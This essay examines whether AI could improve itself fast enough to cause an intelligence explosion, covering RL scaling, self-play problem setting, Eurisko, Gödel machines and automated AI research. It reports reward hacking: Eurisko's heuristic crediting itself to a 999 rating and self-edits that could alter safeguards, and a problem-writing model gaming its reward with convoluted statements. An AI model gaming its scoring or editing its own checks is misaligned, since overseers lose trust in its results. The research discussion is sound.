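Only the final answer is marked, so nobody has to show the model how to reason. But if all 16 answers get the same mark, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from them. When a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, only about one group in 60 contains a correct answer. The method therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

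Companies have expanded this kind of training quickly. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI used more than ten times as much of it for o3 as for o3's predecessor, o1. Such jumps were feasible because companies started from a low level. For DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model from early 2025, reinforcement learning took only 3.75 percent as much compute as the initial training. A tenfold increase from that level would raise total training compute by about a third, but a second tenfold increase would more than triple the total.

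### Where the curves flatten

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on finding out how far the gains go. In most of their runs, they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 53,000 mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, they tested it on 1,000 problems that they had held back. After a fast initial rise, the share of correct answers followed an S-shaped curve:

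gain so far = total possible gain × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute used for reinforcement learning, C_mid is the amount at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. In one set of runs, B was about 2. With that value, a model that has used ten times C_mid has made 99 percent of its total gain, so the second half of the improvement takes only about a tenfold increase in compute.

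The longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours. A curve fitted to the first half of the run predicted the second half well, and the model levelled off at about 65 percent correct. The researchers also fitted a power law, the type of curve that describes scaling, to the same first half, and it predicted that the model would eventually get everything right.

Any score capped at 100 percent must eventually flatten, so an S-shaped curve alone is weak evidence of a limit on ability. This curve flattened while more than a third of the answers were still wrong, which is better evidence that the method had saturated. But the ceiling applies to one model, one set of problems and one training recipe, and several changes could raise it. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the ceiling of an early recipe from 52 to 61 percent. Letting the model reason at greater length and using larger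 batches of problems also raised the ceiling. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

As in Go, people made all of these changes. Within a run, a model's improvement at mathematics doesn't make the next training step faster or more effective.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model's score can rise because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these possibilities in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models many attempts at each problem. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts.

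Suppose a model solves a certain problem 1 percent of the time. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, called pass@256, is 92 percent. If training raises the single-attempt success rate to 50 percent, pass@256 rises only to nearly 100 percent. If training instead lowers the single-attempt rate to 0.01 percent, pass@256 drops to 2.5 percent, even though the single-attempt rate has fallen by less than one percentage point.

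Yue and colleagues compared trained models with their starting models on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the starting models overtook them when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a starting model with 32 billion parameters led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt score from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts steadily fell. Starting models could solve nearly all the problems that their trained versions could.

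Yue and colleagues conclude that the starting model limits what the trained model can solve, and that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. By contrast, they found that distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, did extend what the student could solve. But distillation requires someone to build the stronger model first.

Longer training seemed to give a different result. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL project (2025) trained a small model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks and reported that the model learned new solution strategies beyond the starting model's abilities.

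Experiments from 2026 support both sides:

- *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its single-attempt score by 2.1 points but lowered pass@64 from 66.7 to 63.3 percent.
- *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) cites a count on two mathematics benchmarks in which only 0 to 1 percent of problems were solvable by the trained model alone, with up to 1,024 attempts.
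- *AuXSpec* (2026) found the opposite on a different task, turning descriptions of what a program should do into formal specifications. With 256 attempts, the trained model solved 96.3 percent of the problems and its starting model 85.7 percent. The trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model never did, while the reverse happened once.

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both patterns in the same models. They trained the openly available models Qwen and Gemma on 48,000 mathematics problems. The most common result, especially in mathematics, was the one Yue and colleagues had described. But on BoxNet, a reasoning task, training raised Qwen's single-attempt score from 3.8 to 9.9 percent and its pass@1024 from 34 to 51 percent. Large gains in coverage generally appeared where the starting model had solved few problems.

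To explain this, Cheng and colleagues treat each answer as a choice of strategy followed by its execution. Training shifts the model towards strategies that worked on the training problems. The model then solves more problems if a useful strategy was rare before, but fewer if training suppresses a strategy that some problems need. After training, the Qwen model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, down from 3.24. Even so, 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the starting model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, the starting model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used a faster search in 11 of its 16 answers.

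A strategy missing from 16 answers isn't necessarily new, since one with a 5 percent chance of appearing in each answer would be missing from all 16 nearly half the time. Comparisons of pass@k curves can also mislead, because starting models tend to write longer answers and a length limit therefore cuts off more of them. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) warns that this can create an apparent crossover between the curves or hide a real one.

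The claim that reinforcement learning never adds abilities is therefore too strong, although in mathematics it often seems to add few. The distinction between adding abilities and making existing ones more reliable also matters less than it sounds, because greater reliability on short tasks can make long tasks possible for the first time. If one mistake ruins a task of 100 steps, a model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes it about 37 percent of the time, while a model that gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time finishes it about 90 percent of the time. For such gains to continue, though, error rates would have to keep falling by large factors, and in the experiments of Khatri and colleagues they levelled off.

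### Problems that the model sets itself

A model gradually stops learning from a fixed set of problems, because it gets some right every time and others never. In 2025, several teams tried to avoid this by having the model write its own problems. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave one model two roles. As proposer, it writes small programs and inputs, and a computer runs them to find the correct outputs. As solver, it has to work out the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits a set of examples.

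The solver earns a reward for each correct answer. The proposer earns 1 minus the solver's success rate, but nothing if the solver always succeeds or always fails. If the solver gets a problem right a quarter of the time, the proposer earns 0.75. Problems should therefore get harder as the solver improves.

This seemed to offer for reasoning what self-play had offered for Go. The computer supplies the rules and marks the answers, and the proposer takes the place of an opponent at the player's own level. Programs can also express far more than a board game, since a programming language can describe any computation. Zhao and colleagues used no human-written training problems, but their model scored higher on average in mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of them. Larger models also gained more, with an improvement of 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion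 parameters and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) removes the marking program. One copy of a model, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions, and another copy, the Solver, answers each one ten times. The most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger gets the highest reward when half of the Solver's answers match the most common one, and the Solver trains only on questions where three to seven of the ten answers match it.

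After three rounds, the average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model had risen from 42.6 to 49.9. Questions from an untrained Challenger produced about a third of that gain. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, reached its best score after one round, and the 4-billion-parameter model after three. Further rounds made the models worse. A likely reason, according to VentureBeat, is that the Solver was learning to give the majority answer, and as the questions got harder, the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79 percent in the first round to 63 percent in the third.

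Repetition may be another reason. *R-Diverse* (2026) reports that the questions a model sets for itself can look varied while testing the same underlying skills, and that later rounds return to earlier kinds of question. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) also found that the model writing the problems stagnates early, and that standard measures of variety don't detect this.

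Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) kept the loop going for much longer in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*. They used Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check, and a fixed set of 3,323 target problems. For each target the solver hadn't yet proved, a second copy of the model, the problem writer, produced a simpler, related problem. A third copy, the Guide, scored each new problem for relevance and clarity. The solver then attempted every target and every new problem eight times.

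The solver kept improving for 200 rounds. Its performance ceiling, estimated by fitting a curve, was 7 percent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning on the target problems alone. The self-play system also solved almost a tenth of the 1,346 target problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved in 4 million attempts, though it made 8 million attempts. This is good evidence that a model can keep improving by setting itself problems after practice on given problems stops helping.

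The headline comparison is less impressive than it looks. The 7-billion-parameter solver eventually solved more of the targets than a 671-billion-parameter model did, but by then it had made about 1,900 attempts per target, including those on related problems, and a target counted as solved if any attempt had ever worked. The larger model had four attempts at each problem.

Self-set problems also allow some feedback, because a better solver can learn from harder problems. This feedback wasn't enough to make progress accelerate for Bailey and colleagues, whose results follow the same kind of S-shaped curve, with a fitted ceiling at 67.1 percent of the targets. When they stopped training the problem writer, the solver quickly mastered every problem the writer could produce.

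### Transfer to other subjects

For training on mathematics and code to produce an intelligence explosion, it would have to improve many other abilities too. Some early results were encouraging. Zhao and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models only on programming problems, and their mathematics scores rose by 10.9 and 15.2 points. Huang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on mathematics, and its average score on three general reasoning tests rose from 26.3 to 31.2.

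Some of these gains may come from learning how to take a test. Yue and colleagues note that models with only their initial training often give badly formatted or nonsensical answers. In Huang and colleagues' results, one 8-billion-parameter model rose from 11.7 to 23.0 on the general tests, but it reached 21.3 when the Challenger writing its questions was untrained. Much of the ability was probably already there and the training brought it out, since practising unoptimised mathematics questions is unlikely to have made the model nearly twice as good at reasoning across many subjects.

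Cheng and colleagues found that transfer depends heavily on the model. Training on mathematics always improved mathematics, but on many other tasks the Qwen and Gemma models' scores moved in opposite directions, despite training on the same problems. Adding 5,000 programming problems improved the Qwen model's programming but not its performance on every other task. Their account of strategies predicts this unevenness, because training should help with tasks that need the strategies it favoured and hurt performance on tasks that need the ones it suppressed.

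This kind of breadth exists, but it is uneven and much weaker than the breadth that comes from scaling. Most of the tests have answer keys, even in subjects the model didn't practise, because researchers need a way to score them. They therefore provide little evidence about whether the same training improves useful work that is harder to score, such as writing a business plan or choosing a research question.

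Researchers are trying to extend the loop to such work. *Dr. Zero* (2026) applies self-set questions to systems that look up answers with a search engine. *G-Zero* (2026) attempts self-play for open-ended writing, and *J-Zero* (2026) adds a model that acts as judge. The quality of the marking matters more as answers become harder for a program to check.

### When the marking goes wrong

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a good mark, whether or not it is what the designers wanted. Even when the answer key is correct, training can reward bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues read one trained model's answers to the six hardest competition problems it had solved. For two of the six, they found no correct chain of reasoning behind the right result. Training on such answers would reward a lucky guess as much as sound reasoning.

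A more systematic failure appeared when Bailey and colleagues removed the Guide from their system, so that the problem writer earned reward only for problems that the solver could prove sometimes but not too often. The writer learned to produce long, convoluted statements, many of which joined several claims with "or". Fewer than 10 percent of the target problems had conclusions of this kind, but more than 80 percent of the writer's problems eventually did. Its conclusions also became nearly ten times as long as those of the targets.

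Without the Guide, the writer did better by its own measure, producing far more problems of suitable difficulty, but the solver learned less from them. The fitted ceiling was 65.5 percent without the Guide and 67.1 percent with it, a small difference given that the researchers advise caution about anything below 1.1 points. Performance fell much further when they also stopped showing the writer which targets remained unsolved. The writer still produced plenty of difficult problems, but the system did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning without self-play.

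The failure in these experiments arose because no program could check whether a problem was worth solving. Lean checked every proof, so marking errors weren't the cause. AI research has the same difficulty, since a computer can measure whether a change makes a program faster but can't as easily identify which experiments will produce useful results.

A model can supply some of the missing judgement, as the Guide did, but the Guide needed help from the researchers, who watched a long test run, looked for flaws in the problems and rewrote its instructions to penalise those flaws. When poor marking gets through, training can achieve very little. In *R-Zero*, without the filter that removes questions on which the Solver's answers agree too little or too much, the model averaged 26.7 on the general tests, barely above its score of 26.3 before any training.

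Bailey and colleagues point out that people learn from problems they set themselves even though they check their own work imperfectly, so perfect marking may not be necessary. But they kept their Guide fixed throughout training, and they expect a fixed Guide to be insufficient for the hardest problems. The qualities that make a problem useful change as the solver improves, so the Guide would have to improve too.

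## Programs that rewrite their own code

In self-play and reinforcement learning, the system gets better, but the procedure that improves it stays the same until people change it. Since the 1970s, a few researchers have tried to remove this limit by building programs that rewrite the rules or code they use to improve themselves.

### Eurisko

The first serious attempt grew out of AM, a program that the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote in 1976 to look for interesting ideas in mathematics. AM used heuristics, or rules of thumb. *Discovery Systems* (Haase, 1987) describes one by which AM defined a new concept from the overlap between two others when some but not all examples of one were also examples of the other. AM arrived at the prime numbers by applying this rule to factorisations that consist of exactly two numbers.

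AM eventually stopped producing good ideas, and Lenat thought it needed new heuristics for the new fields it had reached. His next program, Eurisko, stored heuristics in the same format as any other concept, so that heuristics could examine, change and create other heuristics.

In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) describes the program Eurisko changing one of its own heuristics. The heuristic had often succeeded, so Eurisko followed another heuristic and generalised it, replacing an "and" with an "or" in the condition that determined when it might be relevant. The new version met this condition much more often but wasn't useful any more often, so Eurisko deleted it. Eurisko then wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake, and kept one permanently, a rule against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions.

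Lenat applied Eurisko to eight subjects, including mathematics, chip design and its own programming language. Its best-known success came in the wargame *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship has about 50 adjustable features and a fleet can have up to 100 ships, so nobody can try every design.

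Lenat first entered 146 concepts by hand to describe the game to Eurisko. Eurisko then simulated battles between fleets, compared the winners with the losers, and turned the differences into design rules that guided its next changes. Most human players brought about 20 large ships, each with one enormous weapon. Eurisko brought 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left Eurisko with 81 ships against 15, and after four exchanges it had 46 against one.

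Eurisko won the 1981 national tournament, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game. The organisers changed the rules to remove the loopholes it had used, and it won again in 1982 with a fleet of fast, unarmoured ships. Many of its old designs were illegal or useless under the new rules, but most of its general rules of thumb about the game still held. One was that the best value for a feature is usually close to the extreme but not at it.

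These wins are weaker evidence of self-improvement than they seem. Each morning, Lenat read through the night's results, deleted heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the victory and Eurisko 40 percent, and thought neither could have won alone. He also acknowledged that the discoveries were mostly quirks of the rules. For example, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough.

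### A rule that credited itself

Eurisko rated each heuristic's worth from 0 to 1,000. One of the first heuristics it created soon reached 999. Lenat was excited until he worked out that the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture.

Reinforcement learning can also reward behaviour that exploits a flaw in the scoring, but a program that can edit all of its code can change the scoring itself. The same rules could have changed any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually set aside a small core of code that the rest of the program couldn't modify. Another rule was that all heuristics written by the machine were terrible and should be deleted. One of the first heuristics Eurisko deleted happened to be that rule itself, which ended the problem.

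If part of the code is protected, the program can't improve that part. But full access didn't bring much improvement either. Lenat deliberately let Eurisko modify its control code, which chose what to work on and which rules to apply. He reports that its attempts to change that code always produced bugs.

### Why the discoveries dried up

In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), Lenat and Brown wrote that AM was limited mainly by its failure to find powerful new heuristics for the fields it had uncovered. Learning such heuristics had proved much harder than Lenat expected.

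According to Lenat, AM succeeded early on because it stored each concept as a small program in the language Lisp, in which useful mathematical ideas tend to be very short. A small change to one of them therefore often produced another useful idea. As AM built on its own discoveries, the definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and the same kinds of change rarely produced anything worthwhile. Such changes were even less likely to improve heuristics, many of which had conditions or actions more than a page long.

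The remedy was a new format that spread each heuristic over dozens of small, labelled slots. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to 3, and changes began to produce useful heuristics again. But the format had to keep growing, with about one new type of slot for every seven heuristics. Eurisko rarely invented slots, and Lenat did much of the work. In 500 hours of running on mathematics, Eurisko produced about 200 interesting concepts but only 11 valuable new heuristics, none of them both powerful and specific to the field.

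Haase, who partly rebuilt both programs, found a related problem. A discovery program can keep going only if it can use its new concepts as material for further discoveries. One of AM's most important heuristics detected that lists could be grouped by length and used a standard list to represent each group. This led AM from set theory to numbers. But the heuristic could detect only a few predefined ways of grouping lists, and the numbers it produced had no structure that it could group again, so it was never useful afterwards.

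These explanations are plausible but not well tested. Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, called AM a methodological failure because nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find out why it succeeded and failed. Lenat admitted that his account was circular, since he had derived his principles from the programs he used them to explain. If he is right, though, a self-improving program needs both the ability to edit itself and a way of proposing changes that stay useful as it becomes more complicated.

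### The Gödel machine

In 2003, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter kind of self-modification, the Gödel machine. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes it as a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite will increase expected utility, the average value of the results it expects. In principle, it can change any part of its code this way.

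Requiring a proof that each change increases utility would have stopped Eurisko's self-crediting rule, provided that utility depended on actual discoveries and not on the program's own ratings. It would also remove the need to test dangerous changes by running them. But for many years nobody could build a practical Gödel machine.

It is hard to prove that a change will improve a modern coding agent, which combines a language model with software that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. A programmer can prove that one sorting method takes fewer steps than another. Proving that an agent will fix more bugs if it sees only the relevant lines of a file is much harder, because the proof would need a mathematical account of how a network with billions of parameters responds to those lines, and of the bugs the agent is likely to encounter. Even if a proof exists, finding it might take more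 computing time than the change would save.

Large language models offered a way around this problem because they can suggest sensible changes to long programs, which Eurisko's simple operations could not. Researchers could then replace the proof with a test.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) applies this idea to coding agents. The agent rewrites its scaffold, the software around its language model, but the model itself stays the same.

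1. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, starting with a simple one.
2. It selects one or more agents from the archive as parents.
3. Each parent modifies a copy of its own code, which creates a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. It adds agents that work to the archive, discards the others, and selects parents again.

The archive matters because the best agent today may not lead to the best agent later. A new tool might lower an agent's score until a descendant learns to use it. A system that kept only the highest-scoring agent would lose that tool, while an archive lets the search continue along several branches.

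Because rewriting an agent is a programming task, an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at rewriting itself. This feedback is more direct than any in AlphaGo Zero, where skill at Go did not help design a better search. But it is still incomplete, because the process that maintains the archive and selects parents is fixed. Like Lenat's protected core, this prevents an agent from changing the rules of its own selection, but it also means that only people can improve those rules.

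Tests are also much weaker than proofs. If an agent solves 50 out of 100 test tasks, chance gives that score a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Reducing the margin to one point would take 10,000 tasks. Early changes may be large enough to stand out, but as the gains shrink, the system needs more test tasks to tell a real improvement from a lucky result. A test also provides little evidence about performance on very different tasks.

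Several successors change what the search selects or what the agent may edit. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how productive its whole line of descendants is. Suppose one agent solves 30 percent of tasks and its descendants average 28 percent, while another solves 25 percent and its descendants average 35 percent. A search based only on the agents' own scores would choose the first, although the second has better descendants. An intelligence explosion requires agents that are good at producing better successors, and this measure comes closer to capturing that ability than an agent's own task score does.

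Live-SWE-Agent (2025) changes its own tools while working on a software problem, rather than in a separate round of evolution. Gödel Agent (2025) and Hyperagents (2026) go further by letting the system edit the procedure that makes the modifications. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* credits these two with gains across several domains. Lenat's Eurisko had the same freedom, but the newer systems are far better at programming. An editable procedure still doesn't guarantee acceleration, because the next improvement may be harder to find.

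### AlphaEvolve

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves the software around a model. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in May 2025, can also improve software that helps build the model. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how it works. A person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator program that scores the results. Language models then propose changes to the code, the evaluator scores each new version, and the best correct versions go into a database from which the next round draws. The system also preserves some variety so that one early success doesn't dominate the search.

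This method works for many kinds of problem, as long as a program can score the answer. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design, compiler-generated code and kernels for matrix multiplication among the method's uses. A kernel is a small program that carries out a basic operation on a chip. Researchers have since applied AlphaEvolve to open problems in mathematics. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) mentions new results on how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to problems such as planning a travelling salesman's shortest route. As with AlphaZero, the method applies much more broadly than any one of its products, since a faster kernel doesn't help with planning a route.

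People still do much of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of mathematicians and other experts using AlphaEvolve, reports that these experts spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the scoring before the system produced valid solutions. This is a more limited role than Lenat's daily weeding, because the experts don't have to judge every candidate. But they still have to decide what to score, which is part of research too.

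Kernels matter because training a language model consists largely of multiplying matrices. Google has used code that AlphaEvolve improved in training its own models. This creates a loop in which better models generate better code, which reduces the computing time needed to train the next model.

The strength of this loop depends on how much of the training time the improved code takes up. If a kernel accounts for 10 percent of the time and becomes 25 percent faster, training takes 2 percent less time. If Google used the saved time for more training, the next model would gain about 0.13 points on Epoch's index, assuming 15 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The saving is worth a lot of money to a company that trains huge models, but it does very little to improve the next round of suggestions.

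### Growth spurts

Cunningham and colleagues think AI will very likely help more with some parts of model development than with others. They expect this to cause growth spurts, in which progress speeds up because AI is improving one part quickly, and then slows down again.

Some parts of the code have little room for improvement. If a kernel already uses a chip at 50 percent of its maximum efficiency, even a perfect kernel can only double its speed. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may have much further to go. An automated search may be equally good at improving both, but it will run out of improvements to the kernel much sooner.

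The other reason is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described, in which an improved part soon stops being the one that matters most. Suppose a process has two steps that each use one unit of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. The other step will still use one unit, so the process can never become more than twice as fast.

| Times the first step has doubled in efficiency | Total cost | Overall speed | Gain from the latest doubling |
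|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.60 | 20% |
| 3 | 1.125 | 1.78 | 11% |
| 4 | 1.063 | 1.88 | 6% |
| 10 | 1.001 | 1.998 | 0.1% |

After ten doublings, the first step is 1,024 times as efficient, but the whole process is not quite twice as fast. If the first step's efficiency could double only once, overall speed would rise by at most a third.

This makes acceleration much harder to sustain. When the two steps take equal time, the percentage growth of the whole process speeds up only if the improved step has a feedback exponent above 1.5, rather than 1. This threshold rises towards 2 as the other step takes up nearly all of the time. Even above the threshold, the improved step couldn't make the whole process more than twice as fast, so the acceleration would be brief.

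A similar limit applies to a coding agent whose underlying model is fixed. Suppose it fails 80 out of 100 tasks, 50 because of clumsy tools and 30 because the model doesn't understand the problem. Perfect tools would raise its score from 20 to 70. Fixing the other 30 failures would require a better model, or at least a scaffold that makes up for the model's lack of understanding. The model also proposes the changes to the scaffold, so its blind spots limit which improvements the search is likely to find.

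Gains can be large even when the model is fixed. Search added more than 2,000 Elo points to AlphaGo Zero's network without changing it, although each move took much more computation. A scaffold that makes good use of extra attempts and reliable tests could also bring a large gain. In other cases, separate improvements multiply. If one change makes every training step twice as fast and another cuts the number of steps needed to a tenth, training becomes twenty times as fast. The ceiling of two in the table applies only when the resource requirements are added together and AI can't reduce one of them.

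### If the system can retrain the model

Defenders of the intelligence explosion can reply that later systems won't have to keep the model fixed. A system could improve its training code, train a new model, and have that model rewrite both the training code and the scaffold. The next round could then improve whatever part had held back the previous one. In the two-step example, if every round halved the time for both steps, the whole process would double in speed each time. Yudkowsky's explanation of Engelbart's failure supports this reply, since he thought Engelbart's tools stalled because they never improved the minds using them.

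The reply is right about what the growth-spurt argument can establish. Cunningham and colleagues say that a spurt will stall unless AI also speeds up progress on the part that has become the bottleneck, and nothing in their model rules out that speedup. But testing a change to a model takes far more resources than testing a change to a scaffold. Lenat met a small version of this problem with Eurisko. Testing a new heuristic took about ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the heuristic was any good. Researchers testing a new training method have to train at least a small model with it, and the benefits of some methods appear only at large scale.

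The cost of each test matters because most proposed changes fail. In chip design, Eurisko found about one interesting device for every 500 plausible candidates. If a system that designed training methods had the same success rate, each success would cost $5,000 at $10 a test, but $5 million at $10,000 a test. A better model might propose fewer bad ideas, or predict which ones will fail before they are tested. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are cheap to check, such as making an existing model run faster or getting better answers from it, and less in designing new architectures. An intelligence explosion would need AI to become good at research whose results are expensive to check as well.

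## Automated AI research: are the gains large enough to feed themselves?

Most of the methods described so far needed people whenever they reached a limit. Researchers merged the original AlphaGo's two networks into one, invented the transformer, and rewrote the Guide's instructions when a model generated bad practice problems for itself. A system that could do AI research would take over this work. When one technique stopped yielding gains, it could look for another. Automated AI research is the strongest current candidate for a method that both keeps yielding gains and speeds up its own next round.

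### One method or many

The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, kept yielding gains long after its early ideas were used up. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of prediction error as fast as possible on eight AI chips. According to METR (2026), 36 people set 77 records between May 2024 and March 2026, cutting the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One breakthrough was Muon, a new way of updating a network's weights that developers later used in the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. But most of the later progress came from improvements that each cut the time by 8 percent or less.

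Whether this is one method or 77 depends on what we count. The contestants all repeated the same procedure of proposing a change, testing it and keeping it if it worked. If we count that procedure, research is the method and Muon is one of its products. The argument for an intelligence explosion works either way, and Chalmers defended the version with a series of techniques.

The choice does affect which evidence matters. If research is the method, the saturation of one technique matters little compared with whether new techniques get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them. Hanson's objection is also somewhat weaker, because a single innovation that worked over many orders of magnitude would be almost unprecedented, while most technologies improve through a long series of ordinary ones. But he also thought that such a series requires thousands of small insights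 from a large community, which Engelbart's team didn't have.

AI companies may soon be able to run a community of that size. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens, or pieces of text, a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. At that rate, 10 trillion tokens a day is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that the leading companies now employ. The paper says its estimate could be ten times too high or too low.

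This assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's models. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), point out that the first of these systems might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. Later efficiency improvements would lower the cost, so the workforce would still grow, but its initial increase might be modest.

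A very large workforce would make research faster, but that alone would not produce an explosion. The pace would keep rising only if the improvements the workforce found added enough further research capacity.

### The condition for acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues state what this requires when the supply of chips, data and human researchers is fixed. Only their research loop is then left, in which better algorithms and more capable AI improve each other. Progress accelerates by itself if a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency leads, through this loop, to a further gain of more than 1 percent:

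return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Each response is the percentage change in one quantity when the other rises by 1 percent. "Capability" here means ability at AI research, which could improve while other abilities lag behind.

The condition follows from the growth equation that Ord used. With R for research effort and A for algorithmic efficiency, the equation is:

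speed of progress = k × R^λ × A^(1−β)

If R stays fixed, the feedback exponent is 1 − β. But if AI does some of the research, a 1 percent rise in A also raises R by m percent, where m is the product of the two responses. The exponent then becomes 1 − β + λm, which is above 1 if λm is greater than β, or equivalently if (λ/β) × m is greater than 1.

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. When efficiency grows by a steady percentage each year, R^λ and A^β must grow at the same rate, so λ/β equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. Researchers can therefore estimate the ratio from these two growth rates without knowing λ or β separately.

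If AI systems did all the research and their number grew in proportion to efficiency, m would be 1 and the outcome would depend only on the return to research. Many discussions of automated research assume this. People still do much of the work, so m also depends on how much a better model helps them.

### A first calibration

Cunningham and colleagues apply rough numbers to the condition. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. Research effort seems to grow at about the same rate, with staff at the leading companies growing two- to threefold a year and the world's stock of AI chips about 3.3-fold. These similar growth rates imply a return to research of about 1.

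They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index and assume that a 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency raises it as much as 1 percent more training compute, which is about 0.065 points. To meet the condition, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1 percent, so a full point must raise it by about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15 percent more productive.

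The available evidence suggests a smaller effect. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8 is about 9 percent per point, which makes the product of the three factors about 0.56, well short of the threshold of 1. To reach that threshold, Claude would have had to make research roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points.

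The fourfold figure is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. People are also only one input to research, so making them four times as productive wouldn't quadruple the whole effort. In a METR survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains would be 2 to 4 percent per point.

Other weaknesses could make the estimate too low. It is an average over about a year, and the effect of each point has probably been rising, since early models were of little use to researchers. If the effect had risen steadily from zero to 18 percent a point, the average would be 9 percent, but the effect of the last two or three points would already have passed the threshold.

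The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency grows, and the threshold varies a great deal depending on which estimate is used in the condition.

| Estimated yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Extra research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (initial training, small models) | 0.37 | 42% |
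| 2.5-fold (initial training, largest models) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the figure used in the calibration) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

*All rows assume that research effort triples each year.*

Under the highest estimate, 9 percent per point would already be enough to meet the condition, but under the lowest, even Anthropic's self-reported gain is less than a quarter of what is required. The lowest estimate may be the most relevant to a project with a fixed number of chips, because algorithms that work best at large scale would help such a project less.

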